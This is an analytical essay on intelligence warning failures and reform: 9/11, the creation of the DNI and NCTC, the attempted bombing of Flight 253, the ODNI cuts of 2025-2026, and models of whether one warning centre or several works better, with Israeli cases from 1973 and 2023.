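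Pillar is defending an organisation he helped to run. But Rovner and Long, in *How Intelligent Is Intelligence Reform?* (2006), also told Zegart that the strategic warning had been accurate. Dahl, in *Warnings Unheeded, Again* (2020), agrees that the gap was in specific intelligence, and Zegart accepts that senior officials understood the danger. Pillar complains, with some justification, that the Commission judged the agencies mainly by their formal estimates and overlooked briefings, memos and Clarke's meetings.

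His account of the center as an owner is only partly convincing. It had taken over formal responsibility for warning of terrorist attacks from the National Intelligence Officer for Warning. It could ask the NSA for more information, and its chief's boss, Tenet, met the president daily in 2001. But this access, power, duty and route were of limited use because its staff had little time to think. Most of its thirty to forty analysts dealt with questions of collection. It set up a branch for strategic assessments only in July 2001, and the branch's new head started work on 10 September.

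The Commission found that the center had used the Cold War warning methods only for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It had not worked out how terrorists might use an airliner as a weapon or listed the signs to look for, such as suspects learning to fly large jets. Such a list could have led the same analysts to see both the Phoenix memo and the Moussaoui arrest. The Federal Aviation Administration's intelligence office did list a suicide hijacking among its scenarios in August 1999, but judged it unlikely because it would give al-Qaeda no chance to bargain for the release of prisoners. Clarke, who had run an exercise in 1998 about a stolen jet loaded with explosives, doubted that a warning about suicide hijackings would have stood out among so many other theories. That's a fair objection to a prediction, but someone using an indicator list only has to notice when a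 report matches an item on it.

Responsibility for analysing a suspect could also lapse within the center. In 1997 it gave the file on Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, later the main planner of 9/11, to a new branch that hunted fugitives, because prosecutors had indicted him. After that, no unit had the job of analysing new reports about him. In spring 2001 the CIA was studying a suspected al-Qaeda plotter known only as "Mukhtar". On 28 August the bin Laden unit received a cable saying that "Mukhtar" was Mohammed's nickname, but nobody connected him with the plotter.

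### Where an owner was missing

The finding that nobody was in charge fits some of the six steps from evidence to action much better than others.

| Step | What went wrong | Was the job vacant? |
|---|---|---|
| Collect | Nobody followed the men after Bangkok | No, but headquarters and the field each left it to the other |
| Share | The CIA kept the visa and the flight from the FBI | No; the bin Laden unit had the facts and a procedure |
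| Join together | Nobody compared Mihdhar, Phoenix and Moussaoui | Yes |
| Judge | The Counterterrorist Center did not analyse how terrorists might use an airliner as a weapon | No for threats abroad, yes for weaknesses at home |
| Tell a decision-maker | FBI supervisors did not take the cases to the top | No |
| Act | Domestic agencies had no plan | Yes |

The best-known mistakes are failures to share information, and Pillar is largely right that preventing them required more care rather than a new office. A CIA officer could have told the FBI about Mihdhar's visa in January 2000 under the existing rules. A case manager with authority over several agencies might still have caught the mistake by asking a week later who was following the men. The manager could also have asked a lawyer in June 2001 what the markings on the NSA's reports prohibited.

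Pillar's argument is weakest on combining evidence and acting on it within the United States. The center belonged to an agency responsible for foreign intelligence, and the FBI, the only agency that collected intelligence on terrorism inside the country, did not combine evidence from its own cases. Nobody at either agency could tell the aviation authorities to change airport security in response to a general warning.

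The government worked together once without any reorganisation. In the last weeks of 1999, after Jordan broke up an al-Qaeda plot and Ressam's arrest led the news, the FBI shared information freely, and warnings reached local police and airport managers who had never seen such material. The Commission thinks much of this cooperation was due to the publicity, along with existing worries about computer failures at the millennium. In the summer of 2001, Tenet and the center tried to raise a similar alarm, but mostly in secret, and the FBI's field offices apparently noticed nothing unusual.

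## A director and a fusion centre: the record of the DNI and the NCTC

Thomas Kean and Lee Hamilton, who had led the 9/11 Commission, told a U.S. Senate committee that their two most important recommendations were a national intelligence director and a counterterrorism centre. The director would be separate from the CIA and the other agencies and have enough power to manage them all. The centre would bring together intelligence on terrorism and draft plans for the whole government to act on.

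Congress created the director of national intelligence (DNI) and the National Counterterrorism Center (NCTC) in the *Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004*, which became law that December. The intelligence agencies' mistaken judgements about Iraq's weapons had added to the pressure for reform. The DNI replaced the CIA's director as head of the agencies, and the NCTC became part of the DNI's office, known as ODNI.

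### The powers in the 2004 Act

| Power | DNI | NCTC |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | Oversees the national intelligence budget, but needs approval to move money | None over other agencies |
| Personnel | Can transfer some staff between agencies, under conditions | Draws its analysts from many agencies |
| Tasking | Sets the priorities that guide collection | Drafts joint plans for the agencies to carry out |
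| Operations | Runs none | Cannot direct the agencies' operations |

On paper, the DNI has more influence over money than George Tenet had before 9/11, but using it requires other people's cooperation. The director can move money between agencies only with the approval of the White House budget office and after consulting the heads of the departments affected (*50 USC 4031*). The departments' own budget officers pay out the money, while the director monitors how they spend it (*50 USC 403-1(i)*). Four months after the Act passed, *Director of National Intelligence*, a briefing for Congress (Best, Cumming and Masse 2005), reported that some observers already doubted whether these powers were enough to manage the agencies.

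The NCTC has access to both foreign and domestic intelligence on terrorism, which no single office had in 2001. The Act also made it the government's "primary organization" for analysing and integrating that intelligence. But Congress left the CIA with its 1947 duty to "correlate and evaluate" intelligence on national security, which includes terrorism. Both organisations therefore had a legal duty to put the same evidence together. In 2006 the DNI issued guidance on how to divide the work.

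### How a name reaches the No Fly list

Before 9/11 the government kept 13 separate watchlists. After the reforms it had one master list and a standard process for adding names to it. An agency or embassy that suspected someone sent the name to the NCTC, which entered it in a large database called the Terrorist Identities Datamart Environment, or TIDE. The NCTC forwarded the stronger cases to the Terrorist Screening Center, run by the FBI, which decided whether to add the person to the master watchlist. Airlines and border officials worked from extracts of that list, including the No Fly list of people barred from planes and the Selectee list of people marked for extra searches.

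Suspicion alone was not enough to put someone on the watchlist. There had to be some sign that the person was, for example, planning an attack, helping terrorists or joining a terrorist group. Somebody therefore had to search the government's files for such evidence and attach it to the person's name. For its *Report to the Director of National Intelligence* (2010), the Intelligence Community Review Panel, led by a former deputy director of the CIA, asked the officers at each stage who did this work.

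| Office | What its officers did | Who they thought had searched the files |
|---|---|---|
| CIA regional division | Asked for the name to go on the list | Unsure what searching the request required |
| CIA watchlisting staff | Put the request into the right format | The regional division |
| NCTC watchlisting staff | Entered the name in TIDE and forwarded strong cases | The agency that sent the name |
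| Terrorist Screening Center | Accepted or rejected the case | The offices before it |

A name could pass through all four offices without anyone doing a thorough search. TIDE did not solve this problem, because it mostly held people already proposed for the watchlist, although many officials thought analysts used it to build up files on suspects from fragments of information.

### The attempted bombing of Flight 253

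On 18 November 2009 a Nigerian man went to the American embassy in Abuja because he was worried about his 23-year-old son, Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab. He said his son had fallen under the influence of religious extremists and planned to spend seven years in Yemen studying Islamic law. He gave the officers copies of his son's passports. He did not call his son a terrorist, and he could not name the extremists.

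The embassy passed the father's warning to the State Department, the NCTC, the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security, and its officials recommended putting Abdulmutallab on the No Fly list. But staff at CIA headquarters and the NCTC decided that the evidence justified only an entry in TIDE. A State Department officer checked whether he had an American visa but left one letter out of his name, so the search missed his valid visa. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on the Attempted Terrorist Attack on Northwest Airlines Flight 253* (2010) concluded that a search by passport number, or one that allowed for misspellings, would probably have found it.

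Other agencies had the evidence that the watchlisting staff lacked. Since mid-October they had been collecting fragments of intelligence about al-Qaeda in the Arabian Peninsula (AQAP), the organisation's branch in Yemen. Some concerned a Nigerian connected with Anwar al-Aulaqi, an American cleric working with AQAP, but gave only part of a name or none at all. An analyst who combined them with the father's account would have had a full name, a passport number and a link to a terrorist group.

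The Senate committee listed fourteen failures that kept this from happening, five of them at the CIA. The CIA officers dealing with the father never received a message that linked his son to Aulaqi. One office at headquarters looked for the name in a system that held only the CIA's own messages. Another searched a database that contained the key reports, but its search was too narrow to find them. The CIA also wrote a report containing the son's biographical details but did not send it to other agencies until after the attack.

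The remaining failures were spread across the government. The NSA did not nominate people for TIDE when it had only a partial name. An FBI analyst could not open relevant reports in the FBI's own systems because her computer profile was misconfigured. The NCTC's watchlisting office added Abdulmutallab to TIDE but, as was its normal practice, did not look for more information about him. Analysts at the CIA, the NSA and the NCTC were focused on attacks that AQAP seemed about to carry out inside Yemen.

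On 25 December Abdulmutallab boarded Northwest Airlines Flight 253 from Amsterdam to Detroit with explosives hidden in his clothing. Dutch officials had questioned him about his immigration status, X-rayed his hand luggage and sent him through a metal detector, which could not detect the explosive. American border officers picked him out because of the embassy's message, but planned to interview him after he landed. As the plane descended, he tried to set off the bomb. It caught fire without exploding, and passengers and crew overpowered him.

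### Why nobody pursued the lead

A review by the White House (2010) contrasted the attack sharply with 9/11, saying that the government had largely overcome the old barriers to sharing and that nobody had stopped the relevant analysts from seeing the evidence. Kean and Hamilton agreed and called the attack a failure of analysis, according to ASIS's *9-11 Commission Co-Chairs* (2010). Analysis was the main problem, because analysts at both the CIA and the NCTC could have found most of the evidence. But these accounts slightly understate the problems with sharing, since at least three of the fourteen failures the Senate committee identified involved reports that did not reach the people who needed them.

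The White House also found that no part of the government had taken responsibility for following the threat through to the end. The CIA and the NCTC had been given deliberately overlapping duties so that one might catch what the other missed, but neither did. The Senate committee likewise concluded that none of the agencies thought it was their own job to follow up every terrorist threat and work out who was behind it.

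The NCTC told the committee that no organisation had sole responsibility for connecting the evidence or for failing to connect it, according to answers quoted in a separate statement by two Republican senators, Saxby Chambliss and Richard Burr. It told the committee's staff that it concentrated on broad assessments and on supporting senior policymakers. Its daily threat report followed only the most serious threats, and no one office examined the rest. By 2009 the law had given the NCTC the job of combining foreign and domestic evidence, which nobody had in 2001, but the NCTC did not believe that it was solely or even mainly answerable for the result.

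Analysts had already given strategic warning that AQAP might attack the United States, and had described the type of explosive that Abdulmutallab used. But no one was responsible for turning that general warning into a search for particular people, such as AQAP recruits with American visas.

The review panel partly defended the analysts. It disliked the phrase "connect the dots" because the useful reports were scattered among thousands of messages a day, and it thought Roberta Wohlstetter's distinction between signals and noise fitted the case better. NCTC analysts had to log in separately to more than 28 databases and systems, most of which could not handle a misspelled name. But even after allowing for hindsight, the panel concluded that analysts could have connected the reports. It was less sure that doing so would have kept Abdulmutallab off the plane, since officials disagreed about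 what the No Fly list required.

### One owner for each warning

The White House decided that the agencies did not need another reorganisation and instead ordered the NCTC to set up a process for pursuing leads on terrorist threats and a team to add evidence to the files in TIDE. The CIA's director told officers to send out counterterrorism reports within 48 hours. The State Department told its staff to search by passport number and to use software that allows for misspellings.

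The most important change came in a memorandum that Dennis Blair, the DNI, signed on 7 April 2010. It separated tactical warning, which it defined as notice that a plot is under way, from "pursuit", the work of finding out enough to stop the plot. The NCTC had to track every tactical warning and make sure one analytical organisation had primary responsibility for pursuing it until somebody dealt with the threat or cancelled the warning. The CIA and the other agencies could still all analyse the same threat.

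A case manager, which the Kuala Lumpur investigation lacked, would have done much the same. The duty also costs little, since it requires no new agency. But it begins only when someone has issued a tactical warning, and in December 2009 nobody had recognised that the father's visit and the reports from Yemen were about the same person. The memorandum alone would probably not have been enough to catch Abdulmutallab. The NCTC's new pursuit teams addressed that problem better, because their job was to investigate fragments too vague to count as a warning.

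The memorandum also stayed within the limits of the 2004 Act. A footnote stated that the CIA did not have to coordinate its operations with the NCTC. The memorandum was the second attempt in four years to settle who did what. The panel approved of it but remarked that there had been many such efforts and that the result would depend on managers.

The government also overreacted for a time. Nominations to the watchlist rose sharply, and the panel cautioned that agencies were issuing so many warnings that they risked creating their own noise.

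### Weighing the rest of the record

The clearest gains were in access to information. By 2009 analysts at the NCTC could consult CIA, NSA and FBI material that their predecessors would have had to ask for, often without knowing that it existed. Their difficulty was now finding the right report rather than getting permission to see it.

Common standards for analysis were a smaller gain. Directive ICD 203 set rules for all the agencies, including a shared vocabulary for probability, so that readers could compare one agency's "likely" with another's. In *Gradually, and Then Suddenly*, a critical history of ODNI, Curlee and Feinberg (2026) think this helped modestly, but point out that the main ideas were in a 1949 book by Sherman Kent, a founder of American intelligence analysis.

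As DNI, Blair wanted the final say over who would be the senior American intelligence official in each foreign country, a role that the CIA's station chiefs had traditionally filled. His predecessors had wanted the same thing but expected to lose. Blair fought for it against a CIA director who was close to the president, and he lost. Curlee and Feinberg argue that the defeat showed every agency how little power the DNI had. They had long careers at the CIA and the FBI respectively, so they may be inclined to see the coordinating office as weak. But the dispute supports their view, because the DNI could not win a fight over personnel with an agency that he supposedly led.

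The absence of another attack on the scale of 9/11 in the United States is only weak evidence that the reforms worked, because such attacks were always rare. Suppose, using invented figures, that without the Act terrorists would have killed hundreds of people in a single attack in the United States about once every twenty years. There would still have been a 33% chance of no such attack in the 22 years after the Act passed. If the Act halved the rate of attacks, that chance would have been 58%. The absence of attacks would therefore be only about 1.7 times as likely if the Act had halved the rate as if it had done nothing. Someone who began with even odds on the two possibilities should end up only about 63% confident that the Act had halved the rate.

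The calculation may also overstate the Act's effect. Since 2001 the United States has fought al-Qaeda abroad and tightened airport security, and either could have reduced the rate of attacks without a DNI.

Flight 253 makes the problem worse, since a count of successful attacks would treat it as a success for the system. Feinstein and Bond, the leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee, said the attack failed only because the bomb did not explode. The review panel wrote that nothing the government did had saved the plane. A better measure would count the plots that agencies found and stopped. The White House and the panel say there were many, but most details are secret, and the officials who vouch for these plots belong to the system being judged.

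### The cuts of 2025 and 2026

In 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then the DNI, announced that she would cut ODNI by nearly half. An ODNI fact sheet says the office had become bloated over twenty years and had taken on work outside its mandate. It says she had already cut the staff by nearly 30%, or more than 500 people, and that savings will reach at least $700 million a year. The savings it lists for particular centres and for the agencies' university total only about $86 million.

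Gabbard scaled back three centres: one for foreign influence on the American public, one for weapons proliferation and biosecurity, and one for cyber threats. The fact sheet calls all three redundant, mainly because the National Intelligence Council, the senior group of analysts under the DNI, already followed the same subjects. She also closed the Strategic Futures Group, which made long-range forecasts, and accused it of pushing a partisan agenda.

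Gabbard left in June 2026, and President Trump made Bill Pulte, a housing regulator with no background in intelligence, acting director. The 2004 Act requires anyone nominated as DNI to have extensive national security expertise, but Trump appointed Pulte without nominating him for the permanent post. Banco (2026) reported in *US intelligence employees brace for cuts under new director* that Trump wanted a smaller office. The senior Democrats on the two congressional intelligence committees warned Pulte not to use a temporary appointment to make lasting changes to the staff, according to DiMolfetta (2026) in *Lawmakers warn acting intelligence chief against major workforce changes*.

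Pulte made them anyway. Within days he had dismissed six people and sent 45 back to the agencies that had lent them, according to CBS News' *ODNI under Pulte fires 6 staff, sends 45 back to home agencies* (2026). A source told CBS that these people had no tasks or outdated ones. By early July, Curlee and Feinberg write, he had removed at least 21 career staff from the National Intelligence Council and asked for a list of about 300 NCTC staff he might dismiss. On 28 July he announced a 30% reduction in ODNI's staff and a fifth round of dismissals, DiMolfetta reported in *Pulte announces 30% ODNI staff reduction hours before Clayton vote* (2026).

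That day the Senate confirmed Jay Clayton, a federal prosecutor and former financial regulator, as DNI by 51 votes to 47. Palmer (2026), in *Secret Chaos Inside Trump's Spy Agency Exposed*, relays a New York Times report that Clayton wanted to return the office to its traditional work of coordinating the agencies. He stopped several of Pulte's projects, including a private dining room, but also dismissed some officials and closed a team that Gabbard had set up to declassify old files. By November he was asking some of the people who had left to come back.

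### Duplication or integration

The case for a smaller ODNI is stronger than Pulte's methods might suggest. Senator Tom Cotton, the Republican who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee in 2025, also wanted to shrink it. ODNI collects almost no intelligence itself, and much of its analysis covers subjects that the CIA, the FBI and others also study. The 2010 panel, which did not want to abolish anything, thought that the rivalry between the NCTC and the CIA's own counterterrorism center wasted effort on both sides. The two centers also competed for the same analysts. Curlee and Feinberg, who are appalled by the recent cuts, still describe the office's effect for most of its existence as modest at best.

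Defenders of the office reply that comparing the agencies' evidence takes people, and that the agencies have little reason to do it for each other. The Senate committee cited inadequate staffing as one reason the NCTC's analysts missed the AQAP threat to the United States. Before that Christmas, the NCTC had been due to lose about 35 posts. The panel considered merging the NCTC's analysts with the CIA's but decided against it, partly because the NCTC had legal access to domestic information that the CIA lacked.

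Both arguments apply to some parts of the office more than others. It is reasonable to cut a centre that mostly rewrites other agencies' reports. But if the NCTC stops making someone responsible for every warning, no other agency has the authority to make the CIA or the FBI take a case. The redundancy argument also holds only if the body that duplicates a centre's work survives. Gabbard justified shrinking three centres by saying that the National Intelligence Council covered their subjects, and less than a year later Pulte removed much of the Council's staff.

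Giving one office the final judgement makes it easier to settle disputes between agencies, but it also gives a president's appointees one place to apply political pressure. In 2025 the Council judged that Venezuela's government had not directed a criminal gang's entry into the United States, which contradicted the Trump administration's case in court. According to Curlee and Feinberg, Gabbard's chief of staff pressed the Council's acting chair to reconsider, and Gabbard removed him that May after he refused.

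It is too early to know whether the cuts have damaged warning. A few quiet months are weak evidence that they haven't, just as twenty quiet years are weak evidence that the Act worked.

The cuts show which parts of the reform were easy to undo. The posts of DNI and NCTC director still exist because only Congress can abolish them. The staff, the analysts' independence and the rule that every warning has an owner depend much more on whoever runs the office, and Pulte made his cuts in under six weeks without a change in the law. Clayton has found some of the cuts easier to reverse than others. His effort has so far concentrated on people whom other agencies had lent to ODNI, according to Political Wire's *New Intelligence Chief Trying to Reverse Staff Cuts* (2026), which quotes NBC News. These people still work in intelligence, so he can ask to borrow them again.

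## One warning centre or several

Tulsi Gabbard justified her cuts to ODNI partly by saying that other offices already followed the same threats. In a 1969 article on overlap in government, the political scientist Martin Landau complained that reformers treated all duplication as inefficiency, while engineers put spare parts into machines on purpose. If a car has two brakes that each fail once in a hundred uses, and their failures are independent, both should fail together only once in ten thousand uses. Agencies that watch the same threat may share sources, training and assumptions, so it is harder to say how many independent checks a government has.

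### The case for one centre

The 9/11 Commission regularly asked its witnesses, "Who is the quarterback?" It wanted the agencies to act jointly, defining a problem together from the start. It distinguished this from cooperation, in which one agency defines the problem and asks the others for help. *U.S. Intelligence Organization and Policy*, a review of three books by the judge Richard Posner, quotes the distinction.

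Evidence can also be much stronger when combined. Suppose, using invented figures, that the chance of an attack is 1% and that three agencies have each seen a different weak sign, each five times as likely before an attack as otherwise. An agency that knew only its own sign would put the chance at about 5% and would probably tell nobody. If the signs are independent, an analyst who saw all three would multiply the odds by 125 and put the chance at about 56%. Assigning more agencies to look at the first sign would not provide the evidence from the other two.

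A single centre also makes it clear who is answerable. After the attempted bombing of Flight 253 in 2009, the government blamed every agency that had held some of the evidence. Garicano and Posner (2010) objected in *What Our Spies Can Learn From Toyota* that "to blame all is to blame none." They compared the intelligence agencies to General Motors before its bankruptcy, when its chief executive admitted that the answer to who was in charge would increasingly be "It depends". They suggested merging most of the sixteen agencies into four, one each for foreign intelligence, military intelligence, domestic intelligence and technical collection.

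People in separate offices may neglect joint work because nobody rewards them for it. In *Why organizations fail*, Garicano and Rayo (2015) give the example of an FBI field agent who could spend the day on his own cases or work with other offices to find patterns that might reveal a terrorist plot. The FBI was highly decentralised, which suited crime-fighting, but Garicano and Rayo think the same arrangement led to the failure before 9/11. Their argument helps explain why the FBI had only two analysts working on bin Laden, a figure Posner gives in *Remaking Domestic Intelligence*, but not why the CIA kept quiet about Mihdhar's visa.

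### The case for several

Posner thought Congress had made a mistake by centralising intelligence in 2004, and compared the new system to a planned economy. The economist Friedrich Hayek had argued that no planner can run an economy well, because the necessary knowledge is scattered among many people and is incomplete and often contradictory. Posner thought intelligence was scattered in the same way. The comparison is limited because, as the review of his books points out, intelligence has no prices. A manufacturer can learn from a rising price that tin has become scarce without knowing why, but somebody has to carry evidence from one intelligence agency to another.

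Posner's practical objections are more convincing. One person can supervise only so many others, so a larger organisation needs more layers of supervisors, and each layer delays orders and loses information. He explained this in an essay published with Becker's *Competition and Organizational Efficiency* (2009).

A merged staff may also come to think alike. Analysts have a reason to go along with the consensus, because they share the blame if it is wrong but take all of it if they dissent alone and are wrong. Discussion does not necessarily help. *Garbage In, Garbage Out?* (Sunstein and Hastie, 2015) describes groups that amplify their members' initial errors, and others that neglect facts known to one member in favour of facts known to all. The second tendency is a problem for supporters of a single centre, because they want it to use facts that only one agency knows.

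Posner also argues, in a passage that appears in *Reading Richard Posner's Preventing Surprise Attacks* (2005), that surprise is more likely when the attacker is weak and the attack seems unlikely to work. The victim discounts the danger, and there are far more possible attacks of this kind than anyone can prepare for. If he is right, a single centre will probably rank the next surprise near the bottom of its list of priorities. If several agencies keep different lists, there is a better chance that one of them will rank it higher.

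Separate centres will not necessarily have different lists, however. After 9/11 Congress gave the agencies a great deal of money, and many offices used it to write about the same things. *From Priest & Arkin's Top Secret America*, an extract from a book on the growth of secret agencies, quotes Custer, the head of the Army's intelligence school. He asked whose job it was to stop everybody from going after "the lowest-hanging fruit", and the answer was that it was nobody's.

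Competition might give agencies a reason to differ. Becker, an economist, considered letting the CIA and the FBI both try to stop terrorism and giving more money to the one that did better. But he saw that each would then have a reason to withhold information from the other. A government also has no equivalent of profit for comparing agencies, and attacks are too rare for counting them to help much.

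Posner's own proposals were a compromise. In 2005 he wanted a small domestic intelligence agency, perhaps with as few as 1,500 employees, alongside an FBI that would keep a large role in that work. This would have given the United States a second agency to detect domestic threats. His 2010 plan for four agencies would have provided less redundancy, because each would have covered a separate subject, leaving many threats with only one agency to assess them seriously.

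*Intelligence Failures* (Garicano and Posner, 2005) analysed both 9/11 and the mistaken belief that Iraq still had weapons of mass destruction. Reformers who think only about 9/11 will want agencies to share more, while those who think only about Iraq will worry that agencies agree too easily.

### How many agencies it should take to raise the alarm

If several agencies watch for a threat, a government needs a rule for what to do when they disagree. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, studied this problem for organisations that choose projects. An organisation can reject a good project or accept a bad one, much as a government can miss a real threat or act on a false alarm. If more people must agree before a project is accepted, the organisation accepts fewer bad projects but rejects more good ones.

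Suppose n agencies judge independently and each raises an alarm with probability p. The chance that exactly j of them raise an alarm is C(n, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(n − j), where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j agencies from n. Summing this over j from k to n gives the chance that at least k agencies raise an alarm.

In another example with invented figures, three agencies each detect a real threat with probability 0.6 and raise a false alarm with probability 0.05 when there is none. A real threat is present in 1% of cases.

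| Who must raise the alarm | Real threats detected | False alarms when there is no threat | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agency, working alone | 60% | 5% | 11% |
| Any one of three | 94% | 14% | 6% |
| At least two of three | 65% | 0.7% | 47% |
| All three | 22% | 0.01% | 95% |

If any one agency may raise the alarm, the government misses a threat only when all three agencies miss it, which happens 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 6.4% of the time. But in 1,000 cases, 10 of them real, this rule catches about 9 real threats and produces about 141 false alarms. Under the majority rule, the government catches 6 or 7 real threats and has about 7 false alarms. The majority rule catches barely more threats than a single agency would, but it produces far fewer false alarms.

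One way to choose between the rules is to look only at the cases in which they lead to different decisions. *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (1985) uses this method to compare requiring one reviewer's approval with requiring two, by estimating the value of accepting proposals on which the reviewers split. With three agencies, a lone alarm is real only about 2% of the time, or once for every 47 false alarms. Acting on it makes sense if missing a threat is more than about 47 times as bad as a false alarm. When exactly two agencies raise the alarm, there is one real threat for every 1.6 false ones. Requiring all three to agree therefore makes sense only if missing a threat is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a false alarm, which is hard to defend for a catastrophe.

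Even when all three agencies are silent, about one case in 1,300 is a real threat. If a miss does more harm than about 1,300 false alarms, the government should take its precautions all the time, without waiting for a warning. Locks on cockpit doors are a reasonable example, because they are cheap compared with a hijacking.

For a catastrophic threat, these figures support letting any one agency raise the alarm, as long as the first response takes few resources. But they rest on the assumption that each false alarm does the same harm, however many came before it. A rule that produces 141 false alarms could eventually lead officials to ignore warnings, as the Dutch did in 1940.

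Sah and Stiglitz also assume that each person reports only a yes or a no, because sharing all the evidence would be impractical or impossible. This leaves out the main advantage of a fusion centre, which is that it can combine evidence from different agencies. In the earlier example of three weak signs, no agency would have raised an alarm, so no voting rule could have produced a warning.

### Mistakes that every agency shares

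The table's figures hold only if the agencies make their mistakes independently. Suppose instead that something they share, such as a belief that the enemy is too weak to attack, makes all three miss the same 20% of threats. If each agency still misses 40% of threats overall, it must miss a quarter of the remaining 80%, since 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.4. Even if those other misses are independent, the chance that all three agencies miss a threat rises from 6% to about 21% (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25³).

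An inspector who checked the agencies one at a time would notice no change, because each would still miss 40% of threats. Adding agencies would not help much either. Ten independent agencies would together miss about one threat in 10,000, but ten with the shared blind spot would still miss 20%.

Agencies can also raise the same false alarm, which makes a unanimous alarm less reliable. Suppose one dishonest informant fools all three agencies in 2% of the cases without a threat, while each agency's total false alarm rate stays at 5%. The chance that a unanimous alarm is real then falls from 95% to about 10%, which is no better than for an alarm from one agency.

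Something similar happened with Iraq, when the agencies wrongly concluded in their 2002 estimate that it had continued its weapons programmes. Langan Riekhof and Lin recall that the agencies had in mind Saddam Hussein's past use of such weapons and his obstruction of inspectors. Analysts in any agency could reach the same conclusion from that history, so their agreement was weaker evidence than it looked. In June 1950, the State Department and the armed services had likewise agreed with the CIA's view of North Korea.

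Redundancy depends more on how different the agencies are than on how many there are. An agency with its own sources and with analysts trained elsewhere adds more protection than a larger agency that reads the same reports as the others.

### Waiting for someone else to act

Noticing a threat doesn't help if each agency leaves the warning to another. The sociologist Andreas Diekmann called this problem the volunteer's dilemma in 1985. Each of n people gains a benefit b if at least one of them acts, but anyone who acts loses a smaller amount c. Each person therefore wants someone to act, but would rather it be someone else.

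Suppose they cannot talk to one another and all behave alike. Someone who acts gets b − c. Someone who holds back gets b if anyone else acts, and nothing otherwise. In equilibrium the two choices must be equally attractive, or everyone would make the same one, so the chance that all the others hold back must equal c/b. Each person therefore holds back with probability (c/b)^(1/(n − 1)), and the chance that nobody acts is (c/b)^(n/(n − 1)).

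If an agency loses a quarter of the benefit by acting, it would still always act on its own, because the benefit is greater than the loss. With two agencies, the chance that nobody acts is 6%. With ten, each agency holds back about 86% of the time, and the chance that nobody acts is 21%. That chance approaches 25% as the number of agencies grows.

In this model, b is what an agency gains when somebody deals with the threat, which may be far less than the country gains. The cost might be staff time, a quarrel with another department or embarrassment over a false alarm. Real agencies can talk to one another, and one of them often has more at stake than the rest, so the percentages are only illustrations. But real agencies do behave this way. When two future hijackers disappeared in Bangkok in January 2000, CIA headquarters and the officers in the field each left the case to the other. SecurityInfoWatch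 reports that Roderick Kramer, a Stanford professor of organisational behaviour, calls passing off responsibility a typical pitfall of any large organisation.

The political scientist Scott Sagan thinks redundancy can make people less safe. In a 2004 article on nuclear security, he argued that adding guards to a site might make theft easier, because a new guard could be working for the thieves. The guards might also leave the hard work to one another, and managers who felt well protected might take more risks.

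Warning systems have similar problems. Every extra office that reads a secret source is another place the secret can leak from, and in 1941 officials withheld decoded messages from the commanders in Hawaii because they feared leaks. Those commanders, Kimmel and Short, each relied on the other's defences, and either might have done more if he had known he was on his own. Sagan's argument is a good reason to check regularly that a second detector is working, which neither commander did, but it doesn't show that a second detector usually does harm.

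### Israel in 1973 and 2023

Israel came close to having a single centre in 1973. Military intelligence had most of the country's analysts, and its view was in practice the national estimate. Copple writes that military intelligence relied on an informal checklist known as "the Concept". According to this checklist, Egypt would not go to war until it had aircraft that could strike deep inside Israel and enough Scud missiles to deter an Israeli counterattack.

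Major General Eli Zeira, who ran military intelligence, watched Egypt's airfields because Egyptian doctrine called for starting a war with a large bombing campaign. He judged that the Egyptian air force could not be ready before the winter. But Egypt had decided that Israel's air defences were too strong and planned to open with a ground attack across the Suez Canal. It presented its military build-up as its yearly exercise and announced that it was sending 20,000 reservists home. Israel had expected 48 hours' clear warning, but it began a partial call-up of its reserves only on the morning of 6 October, the day of the attack.

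American intelligence could have provided a second opinion. According to Bar, it instead accepted the Israeli view that the movements were an exercise and passed that view back to Israel, which reinforced the original mistake. A reader who saw both assessments would have thought that two services agreed, when the American assessment largely repeated the Israeli one.

Some Israelis judged the evidence differently. In two papers, on 1 and 3 October, Lieutenant Binyamin Siman-Tov, an intelligence officer in the army's southern command, wrote that the exercise might be cover for an attack. His superior did not pass them on. The best late warning came from outside military intelligence, on the night of 5 October, when an Egyptian source told the head of the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, that war would begin the next day.

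The Agranat Commission, Israel's official inquiry into the surprise attack of 1973, wanted to end military intelligence's near-monopoly on assessing intelligence. It recommended a stronger research department in the foreign ministry, an evaluation unit in the Mossad and an intelligence adviser for the prime minister. Copple describes the general aim as making room for more diverse perspectives and for dissent. Military intelligence also set up a small unit to argue against the prevailing view.

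Fifty years later, on 7 October 2023, Hamas surprised Israel with an attack from Gaza. By then both military intelligence and Shin Bet, the domestic security service, were watching the territory. Israel had obtained Hamas's plan, which Israel called Jericho Wall, more than a year earlier. According to Copple, officials in Unit 8200, which intercepts communications for military intelligence, dismissed it as "aspirational". The general view was that Hamas could not carry out the plan and that fear of Israel's response would deter it anyway.

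The 1973 case supports having several judges, because the people who were right worked outside the dominant office or were too junior in it to be heard. The 2023 case is harder for the pluralists, because Israel had more than one intelligence service and they failed for the same reason. Pluralists could reply that Israel never fully tried their remedy, since military intelligence remained the main national assessor. That is a fair point, but there is little reason to think another agency would have rejected such a widespread assumption.

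The Hamas attack of October 2023 also does not support the case for a single centre. Israeli intelligence already had Hamas's attack plan, so pooling more evidence was not the most urgent need. A single centre whose staff shared the prevailing view of Hamas would probably have dismissed the plan too.

Two disasters in fifty years are also weak evidence of how well Israel's arrangements worked between them, because nobody knows how many surprises the extra analysts prevented.

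### Several detectors and one office that must answer

A government can keep several agencies looking for a threat and still make one office responsible for the response. Dennis Blair took roughly this approach to American counterterrorism in his memorandum of April 2010.

A government can also combine the voting rules. Athenarium's *Bureaucratic conniptions* explains Sah and Stiglitz's finding that several parallel chains, each with its own internal check, can do better than a single chain or a group in which anyone may approve a project. Suppose that each of three agencies has two analysts, each as good as an agency in the table, and raises an alarm only if both agree. Each agency then detects 36% of threats, but if any one of the three may raise the alarm, together they detect 74%, with false alarms in 0.7% of cases. The two-of-three rule detected 65% with the same rate of false alarms.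 The improvement requires six analysts instead of three, and false alarms rise again if the two analysts in each agency merely copy each other.

The agencies can more easily keep their judgements independent if they write them down before they meet. They should also send the evidence behind those judgements, including signs too weak to justify an alarm, so that the responding office can combine it.

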